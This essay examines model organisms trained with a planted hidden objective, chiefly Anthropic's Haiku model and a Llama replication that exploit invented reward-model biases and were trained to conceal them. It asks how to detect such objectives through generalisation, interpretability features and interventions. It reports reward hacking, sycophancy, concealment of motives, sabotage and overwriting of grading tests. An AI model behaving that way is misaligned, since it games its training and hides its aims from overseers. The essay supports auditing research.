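# Language models trained with a known hidden objective, and what they show about detecting objectives inside a network

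## What would count as finding an objective inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that writes text one small piece at a time. Its developers choose the data and the scores that shape those numbers, but they do not write an objective into the finished network, and nobody can find one just by looking at the numbers. AI safety researchers who attribute a goal to a model therefore infer it from how the model behaves in unfamiliar cases, what its internal activity looks like, and what happens when someone alters that activity.

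In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built a test case for such arguments. As Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring systems used to train chatbots and to conceal that it did so, and four teams of people then investigated it. Understanding why this was difficult requires knowing roughly how a chatbot is made.

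### How a chat model is made

The first stage, pretraining, trains the network to predict each next token (a word, a fragment of a word or a special character) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

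The next step, fine-tuning on examples, uses the same training method, but the text now consists only of questions with good answers, laid out as conversations. Special markers show whose turn it is. The model writes its reply after a marker called the assistant token, which matters later because it appears in every conversation, whatever the subject.

In the third stage a judge takes the place of the example answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving any answer a single number. The chat model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so that the quantity the algorithm maximises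 is

r = r_θ − λ · D_KL(π_RL ‖ π_ref)

where r_θ is the reward model's score, D_KL measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old one's, and λ sets how much that movement costs. Developers have since added training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where a program can do the scoring. For tone, helpfulness and most of what makes an answer pleasant to read, there is no such program.

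Fine-tuning on examples trains the model to produce particular words, while reinforcement learning, as Lambert describes it, only indicates that one whole response is better than another. The score doesn't indicate why the model produced a response, and two quite different internal processes can lead to the same reward.

### Why reward models can be exploited

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Lambert notes that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model correlates only partly with how useful the chat model turns out to be. If the chat model is optimised hard enough against the reward model, its quality first rises and then falls, while its score keeps climbing. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, because the chat model really does get better at earning a score that is a flawed measure of quality.

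Some reward model errors start in the training data. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among those that human raters chose, so a reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality. Reinforcement learning then turns this slight skew into a large one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that the preference models it tested favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time and, across all the biases it studied, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

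Better reward models still have this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it out by an average of 22.6%. Several of the newer models, trained on data curated to remove a bias toward long answers, had overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

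A reward-model bias is a trait of answers that a reward model scores highly even though people don't want it. Training that exploits such errors is one form of reward hacking. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example in a product. After an update on April 25 that year, GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal.

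### Goals as structures and goals as summaries

Suppose a model flatters people because flattery scored well in training. It may have learned to flatter, or it may have learned to produce whatever scores well, including flattery. Both objectives lead to the same behavior during training, and the behavior differs only in situations that training did not cover. Is there a fact about which objective the model has learned, beyond what it would do?

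The question became pressing in arguments about much more capable systems. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an advanced AI might perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Such an AI would need to have goals, which Carlsmith takes to mean that we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as pursuing goals and reasoning about how to reach them. This definition doesn't specify the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

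Discussions of such systems still often assume that the network has a "goal slot" and, separately, a goal-pursuing engine made up of its knowledge and its ability to plan. If the goal in the slot changes, the same engine pursues the new one. Carlsmith calls this "clean" goal-directedness and contrasts it with a "messy" kind, in which apparent goals emerge from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and habits of attention. People are somewhere in between. They can plan for a task they have never met before, but they also take a cookie from the jar without having decided to. Carlsmith thinks AI systems are quite likely to be messy, and also gives the sceptic a reply that doesn't appeal to goals: "It's a policy. It gets high reward on the training distribution."

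Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, named the two views goal realism and goal reductionism. Goal realism is the view that goals are fundamental to explaining behaviour, which follows from them. Goal reductionism, which they defend, is the view that a network learns many heuristics, each triggered by its context, and that people use "goal" as shorthand for the resulting pattern.

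Belrose and Pope give three main reasons. First, a fully general engine is inefficient because it has to retain information that is useless for the current task in case it is needed for another goal, and training usually favours specialised solutions. Second, they imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's odds of leading to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest odds. The planner contains an explicit inner objective, yet with more search it would find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than clever ways to avoid lawsuits. The third reason comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about frogs. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots eat equally well,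 so selection cannot favour either. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope think the mistake was to suppose that the frog has a goal with perfectly precise content.

The first argument counts against a clean, interchangeable slot, but a network could still contain some messier structure that helps explain its behaviour. The hospital planner shows that an inner objective can be a poor guide to behaviour, not that it always is. On the other side, Carlsmith argues that developers want systems that can cope with unfamiliar tasks and obstacles, and that explicit reasoning towards a goal suits this better than brittle local rules do. Belrose later explained that the critics' attack on realism was a fallback. Their main target was the inference that training will probably produce schemers because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers,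 and on their view that inference fails whatever goals turn out to be.

An experiment needs only a more modest realism, on which a trained network can contain an objective as a real internal structure that explains its behaviour, even if that structure is untidy. Reductionists answer that talk of goals only summarises many learned dispositions. Belrose and Pope, who take the reductionist view, accept that an agent's goal cannot change without its behaviour changing in some possible situation, so both sides have reason to care about behaviour in new cases. They disagree about whether anything inside the network, short of the whole collection of dispositions, explains that behaviour.

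### Looking inside the network

As a model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Each entry in these lists is a neuron, and most neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that tend to appear with one recognisable concept, such as the state of Texas.

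A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network used to find patterns in a model's activations. It learns to rebuild the activations from a large stock of patterns while using only a few at a time. Researchers then read the passages on which a pattern is most active and label it. The labels can be rough. Sheshadri and colleagues examined a pattern in Llama 3.3 70B that is active mainly on technical and scientific writing, including chemistry terms, and also on text about machine learning. Someone who had seen only the chemistry passages would have given it too narrow a label.

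An SAE describes the model's state at one point. A cross-layer transcoder, a related tool, learns to imitate part of the model's computation, so researchers can trace how features in one layer influence those in later layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which map the features that contributed to a single output and the paths through which they influenced it.

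The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". So the model works out the state on the way to the answer. The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", which operates alongside the two-step route. One output can therefore have two causes at once, so an objective and a habit could both contribute to the same behavior.

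A graph of this kind describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original. Suppressing a feature is called inhibition, and strengthening or otherwise adjusting one to shift the output is called steering. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

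Interventions can be simpler than this. Fein and colleagues took a reward model's average activation on wordy correct answers, subtracted its average on concise ones, and scaled the difference to a unit vector p. They then removed that direction from each activation h, leaving h − (p·h)p. This reduced the model's length bias and maintained its accuracy. The same method did not work well for sycophancy, which suggests that some learned tendencies do not lie along a single removable direction.

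### Three criteria

There is no agreed procedure for putting these tools to work on goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states outright that no established methodology exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems, and combines tests of behaviour with a search for internal representations, using a model that navigates a grid towards a target. Adding intervention to that pair gives three criteria:

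1. Generalization: the objective predicts what the model does in cases where training neither demonstrated nor rewarded the behaviour.
2. Representation: an internal feature stands for the content of the objective, and is active when the model acts on it.
3. Causation: changing that feature changes the behaviour as the objective predicts. Suppressing it, for example, should weaken the actions that serve the objective and leave unrelated abilities largely intact.

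Suppose a model puts chocolate in every recipe after training on data that say reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to various other oddities elsewhere. The general-objective hypothesis is that the model pursues high scores from reward models, whatever earns them. The separate-habits hypothesis is that it has learned many unrelated tricks, including adding chocolate. The knowledge-only hypothesis is that it knows what reward models are supposed to favor, as it knows the capital of Texas, but this knowledge doesn't drive its behavior.

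Generalization is mainly evidence against the idea that the model only learned separate habits, since a habit of adding chocolate gives no reason to expect untrained odd behaviour in a poem. It is weaker evidence when the new case closely resembles a trained one, because habits can extend to similar cases. Finding a representation of the objective does little by itself to rule out that the model merely knows about it. A model that has read a lot about reward models will have features for them, and even an explicit scoring component may describe behaviour badly, as the hospital planner shows. Causal evidence directly tests whether the representation drives behaviour. The change has to be specific, though, because enough damage of any kind will stop almost any network from adding chocolate.

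### Why the training has to be known

Even the first criterion is hard to apply to an ordinary commercial model, because nobody can say with confidence which behaviours are missing from its vast training data. Checking the investigators' findings is harder still, because if they report a hidden objective, there is no known objective to compare it with.

A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw so that they can test methods of detecting it. In an auditing game, one team plants the flaw and others try to find it without being told what it is. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage their developer's work. Because they knew which three, they could score the auditor's verdicts, and all five were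 right. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour to compare detection tools. Researchers who control the training can also leave out some cases, then test the model on them to find out whether a supposed objective extends beyond the behaviour they taught.

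## How was the objective planted, and in what sense is it known?

Anthropic's researchers planted the objective in two steps. They trained the model on invented documents about what reward models supposedly score highly, and then rewarded it for acting on most, but not all, of what the documents described.

### An invented study from Oxford

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, was trained. The model's pretraining data included synthetic (machine-written) documents about a fictional academic paper, *Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models*, attributed to a research group at the University of Oxford. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The fictional paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models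 supposedly share.

Many of these are harmless and a few are dangerous. From the examples that Lindsey and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues give, reward models supposedly favour:

- recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish
- Python code with variable names in the style totalCost, although Python programmers normally write total_cost
- numbers with pointless decimal places, as in "July has 31.0 days"
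- a country's population in brackets after its name
- a question about the user's favourite teams in answers about sport
- a reminder to vote in answers about politics
- health advice that doesn't suggest seeing a doctor
- a rhyming verse about the poem itself, after a poem the user asked for
- a reminder to call 9-1-1, the American emergency number, in answers that touch on the law

Nine of the biases apply only to answers in a particular language, such as Spanish. Others, like the one about doctors, are preferences against something. The invented reward models give lower scores to answers that mention climate change, use the scientific names of plants or advise stretching.

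The sillier behaviors are easier to trace to the model's special training. An ordinary model almost never puts chocolate in French onion soup, so when this one does, the training is the obvious explanation. A reminder to vote is weaker evidence, because an ordinary model might add one too.

Training on the documents only gives the model information. After this stage, it could describe the Oxford study correctly and still give normal recipes.

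### Training the model to act on the biases

Anthropic's researchers then fine-tuned the Haiku model on example answers and trained it further with reinforcement learning, so that it acted on 47 of the 52 biases. The other five, which include the verse about the poem and the call to 9-1-1, appeared only in the documents. The chocolate and voting biases are among the 47. In this model and in the later replication, the researchers also penalised answers that revealed the biases or the reasons for acting on them, so that an investigator could not discover them just by asking.

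Anthropic has not released the Haiku model's weights. In December 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues replicated the model using Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta chat model whose weights anyone can download, and published the resulting model and its training data. They used the same documents about the same 52 biases. In the next stage they used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of reinforcement learning, which needs complicated infrastructure.

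DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same question. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, contrast it with ordinary fine-tuning, which makes a target answer more probable. DPO makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. For a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the standard quantity to minimise is

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

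Here π gives the probabilities of the model in training, and π_ref gives those of the model before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. L falls as the new model favors the better answer over the worse one more strongly than the old model did. No separate reward model has to run during training, because the pairs already record which answer is better.

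To make the pairs, Sheshadri and colleagues took questions from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and had the document-trained model answer each one six times. For four of the six answers, they added a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling the model that it was undergoing RLHF and that its goal was to maximise the reward model's score. For these four, they also wrote the opening of the model's private planning, which stated that goal and cited the Oxford study. The other two answers were generated without either addition. A language model acting as a classifier then counted the biases that were both relevant to each answer and present in it, and this count was the reward. The researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring ones. The auditing-agents page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data,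 lists about 63,300 rows in the resulting preference set.

The published bias counts for the two models differ slightly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report 52 biases for Haiku, 47 trained and 5 held out. For Llama, Sheshadri and colleagues also have 52 in the documents, but they divide only 51 of them, into 46 trained and 5 held out, and don't explain the missing one. A likely candidate is a bias against answers admitting that flaws in RLHF affect how models behave, since the concealment training covers it separately. Counting it as trained would make the two splits match.

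### What the researchers know and what they infer

The researchers know which documents they used, which answers they rewarded and which biases they tried to keep out of the rewarded examples, but they do not directly observe what the network learned.

The gap is easy to see in the replication, where the general objective was written in plain English in the system prompt behind most of the answers. The researchers removed the prompt and the planning before training, which left a large set of answers with odd features, such as chocolate in the recipes and decimals in the numbers. The network may have learned the purpose behind those answers, with help from the documents, or it may have learned the odd features one at a time. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the example answers for Haiku also came from a model working under a system prompt, so the same doubt applies to Haiku.

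The researchers may not have held out the biases completely. Sheshadri and colleagues discarded every example in which their classifier judged a held-out bias to be relevant or present. Yet when they used ordinary fine-tuning instead of DPO, the model acted on the held-out biases less often than it had after training on the documents alone. They suggest that the classifier may have missed some examples where a held-out bias was relevant but absent, and that fine-tuning on these taught the model not to act on the bias. With DPO, both answers in such a pair would usually lack the held-out bias, so its absence would mostly cancel out, and the difference between the answers would still favour exploiting biases in general. If so, the model was never rewarded for a held-out bias, but it did see some prompts in training where the bias was relevant.

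Training can also cause unintended changes. Wang and colleagues surveyed what researchers had measured in earlier model organisms. For the Haiku model, they list only the rate of the planted behaviour, with no report on general knowledge, ordinary conversation, or whether its reasoning and activations still resembled those of the unmodified model. They also describe two other models that both showed their planted behaviour 71% of the time, although one had started repeating itself in ordinary chat. In their tests, one simple tool for reading activations tended to work better on models with less of this damage, so such damage can distort conclusions about detection methods.

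Similar behaviour does not guarantee similar internals either. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. Tools for reading the models' internals still worked far better on some models than on others, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the type of model. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into a realistic version of a model's normal training. These results concern how easily the tools can find a quirk, and two networks could contain the same thing in forms that are easier or harder to read. They are still a reason not to infer what a network contains from how it was trained.

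Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, raise a similar problem about beliefs. A model trained to deny a claim may have learned the denial as a conditioned reflex, without believing the claim. They use the term "instillation evidence" for evidence of a belief that comes from how the model was trained. They do not claim that instillation, behavioural or internal evidence is sufficient on its own.

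Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to the Llama replication and to the unmodified Llama. The replication answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective and no when asked whether it had a secret one. It denied having an objective to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly, but claimed to have a secret plan to take over the world, which nobody had planted. The unmodified Llama, which has no planted objective, answered yes to the question about reward models. Concealment training presumably explains some of the replication's denials, but it can't explain the unmodified model's answer, which suggests that this family of models is bad at describing itself.

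Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to improve on this with an add-on trained to make models report their learned behaviours. Asked 100 general questions, the Llama replication with the add-on reported 16 of its 52 behaviours, including one that the training had not directly taught. It never reported that it was trying to maximise reward-model scores. Shenoy and colleagues see this as a limitation of the add-on, which had learned to report only one behaviour per model. But the model may have learned only a collection of behaviours and not the objective, and the training record is consistent with either explanation.

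### Three explanations of the same training

The general-objective hypothesis needs a more exact statement than "the model wants reward", and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) supplies one. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents whatever is grading it and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all, in which case it is not reward-seeking.

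Their test is to train two copies of a model on documents that attribute opposite preferences to the grader, then compare the copies' behavior. Suppose someone applied this test to the Haiku recipe, and one copy's documents described reward models as giving low scores to verses about poems. If the general-objective hypothesis is right, that copy should not write such verses.

In the actual training, the documents and the rewards agree about every trained bias, so chocolate in a recipe can't separate a general aim from a narrow habit. The hypotheses make different predictions elsewhere:

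| Hypothesis | Held-out biases | Features | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General objective:** the model does whatever it believes reward models rate highly | The model acts on them without any reward for doing so, including those unlike any trained bias | Features for reward-model preferences are active when the model acts on a bias, whether trained or held out | Suppressing these features weakens trained and held-out biases together and leaves other abilities largely intact |
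| **Separate habits:** the model has learned many unrelated tricks | The model mostly ignores them, except where they resemble a trained bias | Each trick has its own triggers, such as recipe features for chocolate, and needs no shared feature | Suppressing reward-model features changes little, while suppressing the trigger for one trick leaves the others in place |
| **Knowledge only:** the model knows about the biases, but the knowledge doesn't drive its behaviour | Rewarding other biases does not make the model act on these | Features for reward-model preferences exist, and may even be active in ordinary conversations | Suppressing these features impairs answers to questions about the biases but does not stop the biased behaviour |

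The knowledge-only hypothesis can't explain the trained behaviour by itself. If the model's knowledge of reward models doesn't make it add chocolate, a habit must. In practice, this hypothesis is therefore the separate-habits hypothesis plus knowledge that doesn't affect the behaviour. Mixtures are also possible, as with the two routes to "Austin".

"Resemble" in the second row is a matter of judgement. A reminder to call 9-1-1 is quite similar to the trained reminder to vote, since both are civic advice the user didn't ask for. A rhyming verse about a poem doesn't obviously resemble any of the examples above, so it is the better test.

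The model could also act on a held-out bias without pursuing approval. Before the concealment training, the Llama replication's responses described its odd habits as common among AI language models and attributed them to flaws in reward models. It may have learned to behave like the AI systems in the documents, much as a model can imitate a character described in its training text. Tests on held-out biases alone would not distinguish this imitation from pursuing approval. A test like Højmark's might distinguish them if one set of documents described AI systems as still writing verses about their poems after reward models had stopped favouring them.

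Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as specific to a particular range of inputs. A model might rely on habits in ordinary chat but reason about its grader on tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning exercises. Its responses to short requests for poems and recipes are therefore weak evidence of what it would do on a long programming task.

### The circularity in calling the objective known

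Researchers describe the objective as known because of how the models behave in tests outside the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues say that their model has "internalized" the objective, based mainly on tests with the held-out biases. Lindsey and colleagues similarly argue that Haiku must be following a general strategy, not just repeating the trained biases, because it appeases biases that its training never rewarded. Cooney and colleagues rank this among the strongest checks of its kind in the literature.

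The inference is reasonable, and the model's behavior on held-out biases is evidence against the pure separate-habits hypothesis. But if researchers rely on that behavior to establish that the model has the objective, they can't also count the held-out test as a successful detection method, because a model that failed the test would not have qualified as having the objective.

In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning but chose DPO because the behaviour generalised better with it. This was reasonable, since they wanted a model organism with a general objective. But it means the design does not allow for a model that has the objective and yet does not act on the held-out biases.

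Cooney and colleagues describe the same problem in research on lie detection. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes the opposite of what it asserts, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore build test cases only where some method of detection works. By the same logic, an objective that was visible only in rare circumstances would be unlikely to end up in a collection of known objectives.

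Evidence from features and interventions is more independent, because the researchers did not need it to decide whether the planting had worked. But it is still judged partly against the model's behaviour. When a reward-model feature is active while the model acts on a held-out bias, the internal and behavioural evidence agree. That agreement has some value, but neither kind of evidence shows the objective directly.

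A useful control would be a model rewarded for the same 47 behaviours but trained on documents that attribute them to something else, such as a publisher's house style, and never mention reward models. If a method also flagged reward-model sycophancy in that model, the result would be a false positive.

The training record can be checked without circularity, because the documents about the Oxford study either were in the training data or weren't, and an investigator who claims to have found them is right or wrong. Rules for scoring investigations rely on the training record to different degrees. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) count an investigation as a win only if it uncovers the hidden goal, which assumes that there is one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues award a win if a report establishes that the model knows of its biases as a documented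 phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study. That is easier to check against the record, but a model with 47 separate habits and knowledge of the study that didn't affect its behavior would also meet the standard.

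## Does the behaviour extend to biases the model was never trained on?

The five held-out biases are the simplest way to test whether a model has learned a general objective or just a set of habits. We wouldn't expect a model that has only learned habits such as adding chocolate or writing pointless decimals to start adding rhyming verses to its poems, but we would expect it of a model that does whatever reward models score highly, because the verses also raise the score.

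Anthropic's researchers found that the original Haiku model behaved as the general-objective hypothesis predicts. During fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it acted increasingly often on the trained biases, on held-out ones such as the verse and the call to 9-1-1, and on new biases that appeared only in its prompt.

### The test in the replication

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the test on Llama, using 100 questions written by Claude for each of ten biases: five of the 46 trained ones and all five held-out ones. They wanted questions where the bias plainly applied and acting on it would look absurd. For the bias towards asking about favourite teams, one example was a question about the diameter of a regulation basketball. For the bias against recommending a doctor, one example was a request for home remedies from a user who had been vomiting blood for two days. They sampled one answer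 to each question at each stage of training, and a language model judged whether the answer exploited the bias.

Absurd questions keep false positives down, since an ordinary model seldom asks about a user's favourite team when the user wants to know the size of a ball. But the resulting rates show how often a bias appears when it has an obvious opportunity, not how often it appears in everyday conversation. Biases against something are also harder to judge, because the judge counts them as present when an expected remark is missing, which can happen for many reasons. A single rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate at an earlier stage.

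| Stage of the Llama model | Trained biases | Held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | starting point | starting point |
| Documents, then plain fine-tuning on high-scoring answers | higher | lower than the starting point |
| Documents, then preference training (DPO) | higher, and above plain fine-tuning | higher |
| Documents, DPO, then concealment training | about the same as after DPO | about the same as after DPO |

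The preference-trained model passed the test on held-out biases, and still passed after it was trained to hide its motives. The plain fine-tuned model failed, although it started from the same documents and learned from high-scoring answers in the same data. Fine-tuning made it act on the trained biases more often but on the held-out biases less often, so a high rate on the trained biases doesn't guarantee passing the test. Judging by behaviour alone, the fine-tuned model seems to have separate habits, plus knowledge that it doesn't act on.

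### Why the training method mattered

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect their data filter may have let through examples where a held-out bias was relevant but the answer ignored it. That would happen if the classifier was worse at judging whether a bias was relevant than whether it was present. There is some reason to think it was, because its instructions for judging relevance include both "be inclusive" and, a few lines later, "be conservative".

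A little algebra shows why such leaks would hurt one method and not the other. Suppose a question about law schools slipped through, with an answer that does not mention 9-1-1. Let q be the model's probability of adding the reminder. The log-probability of the answer then splits into two parts:

log π(y|x) = log(1 − q) + log π(rest of the answer)

Plain fine-tuning pushes this sum up. The first term is largest when q = 0, so each leaked example teaches the model to leave the reminder out. DPO works on the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one. If neither contains the reminder, the first term appears in both and cancels:

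[log(1 − q) + log π(rest⁺)] − [log(1 − q) + log π(rest⁻)] = log π(rest⁺) − log π(rest⁻)

The remaining contrast is between an answer with many of the trained biases and an answer with few, and it does not train the model to avoid the reminder. The cancellation is exact only if the chance of a reminder does not depend on the rest of the answer, which is surely not quite true. The trained biases do not have this problem because the researchers never filtered them out.

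Sheshadri and colleagues present this as a conjecture. Someone could check it by reading a sample of the surviving examples, or by removing every question about law or poetry and retraining. If the leaks caused the failed test, the fine-tuned model might still have a fairly general aim and have learned that these five biases are exceptions. If they didn't, it is more likely that a model learns specific habits from copying finished answers, but learns what makes an answer better from comparing better answers with worse ones.

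Haiku's results make it hard to draw a simple rule about training methods. It also went through plain fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning, and its held-out rates rose over the two stages. The reinforcement learning may have made up for the fine-tuning, or fewer examples may have leaked.

### What the documents do by themselves

Training a language model on text about a behaviour can be enough to make the model do more of it, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference between the finished model and ordinary Llama.

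An early demonstration came in January 2025 from Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They continued the training of several pretrained models on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, Claude always exploits flaws in its reward when it gets the chance. In the other it never does. Neither set contained a worked example of the behaviour. The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat a little, such as writing a glowing phone review from a list of specifications, and counted how often they gave in:

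| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude always does this" | After "Claude never does this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model tested | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |

Both sets used words about reward hacking at similar rates, so exposure to the vocabulary cannot explain why the numbers moved in opposite directions. The changes were small in absolute terms, and not every model followed the pattern. Later, more realistic chat training considerably weakened the changes and nearly eliminated the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the tests that graded the model's code.

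A side experiment by Hu and colleagues bears directly on the held-out biases. They took models trained on the documents and fine-tuned them to be helpful, after which all the models rarely reasoned about reward. They then applied reinforcement learning in a toy setting that accepted both honest and exploitative solutions. Every model began to exploit the setting more, but those trained on documents saying that Claude always does this reasoned about reward much more often than the others. A tendency learned from the documents had survived the fine-tuning, though it was barely visible until reinforcement learning brought it out.

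Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Invented stories and articles about AI systems made up about 1% of the training text. The models then answered questions that offered a choice between a well-behaved action and a harmful but tempting one. Without the added documents, the model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Documents about AIs behaving well cut this to 9%, and documents about AIs behaving badly raised it to 51%.

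Some of their questions had no matching documents, so they serve as a rough held-out test. On these questions, the good examples still reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples had no effect. So even within one experiment, documents only sometimes influence behaviour beyond the situations they describe. The text also doesn't have to be about the AI. According to *Social Priors* (2026), descriptions of an AI's users are enough to change how much a model trusts and cooperates with them. Some models in the AuditBench collection also got their hidden behaviour from documents alone.

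The right baseline for the planted objective is therefore the model trained on text about the Oxford study, before any further training. Sheshadri and colleagues used this baseline and found that preference training raised the rates of held-out biases above it. This is evidence against the knowledge-only hypothesis, under which rewarding the model for including chocolate should not make it more likely to write verses about poems.

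It does not settle what the rewards added. They may have given the model an aim, or made it readier to act on everything in the documents, much as the toy setting revived a dormant tendency in Hu's models. The second possibility is close to the imitation worry, that the model behaves like the AI systems it has read about. Højmark and colleagues vetted their own documents for this problem. The documents described what graders reward but not how models respond, because copying a described behaviour would not show whether a model seeks reward.

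### Five is a small number

The replication uses 500 held-out questions but only five held-out biases. The number of biases matters more for the claim that the model will act on biases it was not trained on.

Suppose the later training had no systematic effect on held-out biases, so that the rate for each was as likely to go up as down. The probability that all five go up is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03

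which is about as strong as a sign test on five cases can be. If four or more go up, the probability is 6/32, or about 19%, and few people would be impressed. Asking more questions does not help here. With 100 questions per bias, the standard error on each rate is at most 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is at most half a point, but the best possible result is still 1 in 32. Sheshadri and colleagues write that DPO increased exploitation of the held-out biases, without stating that it did so for each of the five. Even the 1 in 32 is therefore an upper limit on what the sign test can contribute, not a result.

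The sign test is crude. It can understate the evidence because it ignores the size of a change. If a model goes from almost never writing verses about its poems to doing so in half its answers, chance is not a plausible explanation, and we can learn a lot about that model from this one bias. The test can also overstate the evidence because it treats the five biases as independent. The call to 9-1-1 resembles the trained reminder to vote, and if we exclude it, the best possible result weakens to 1 in 16.

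Holding out ten biases instead of five would still have left 41 for training. If each bias were independently as likely to rise as fall, the probability of all ten rising would be 1 in 1,024. Researchers could also train several models and hold out a different five biases from each, which would show whether the result depends on which biases were left out.

*Introspection Adapters* is also limited by the small number of held-out biases. With the self-report add-on, the Llama model reported one of the five held-out biases and 15, or roughly a third, of the trained ones. Five is too few for that difference to mean anything. A model could also name a held-out bias because it remembers the documents, whether or not it acts on that bias.

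The number of biases the model trains on may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to ask when reinforcement learning favours reasoning about reward over behaviours that earn reward without it. It hypothesises that varied training favours reasoning about reward, because a habit earns reward only in its own setting, whereas working out what the grader wants can earn reward in every setting. In the toy model, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still win out if the training is diverse enough. The diversity required grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

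If this is right, training on 46 unrelated biases is more likely to produce a general aim than training on five. An experiment could test this directly by keeping the documents and the amount of training fixed, varying the number of rewarded biases, and checking whether the rates on held-out biases rise with that number.

### Biases that were not on the list

All 52 biases, including the held-out ones, come from the same invented Oxford study. A model that had learned only to do what the study describes would pass the held-out test perfectly. Its objective would still be narrower than reward-model sycophancy, because it would not extend to anything reward models score highly that the study had missed.

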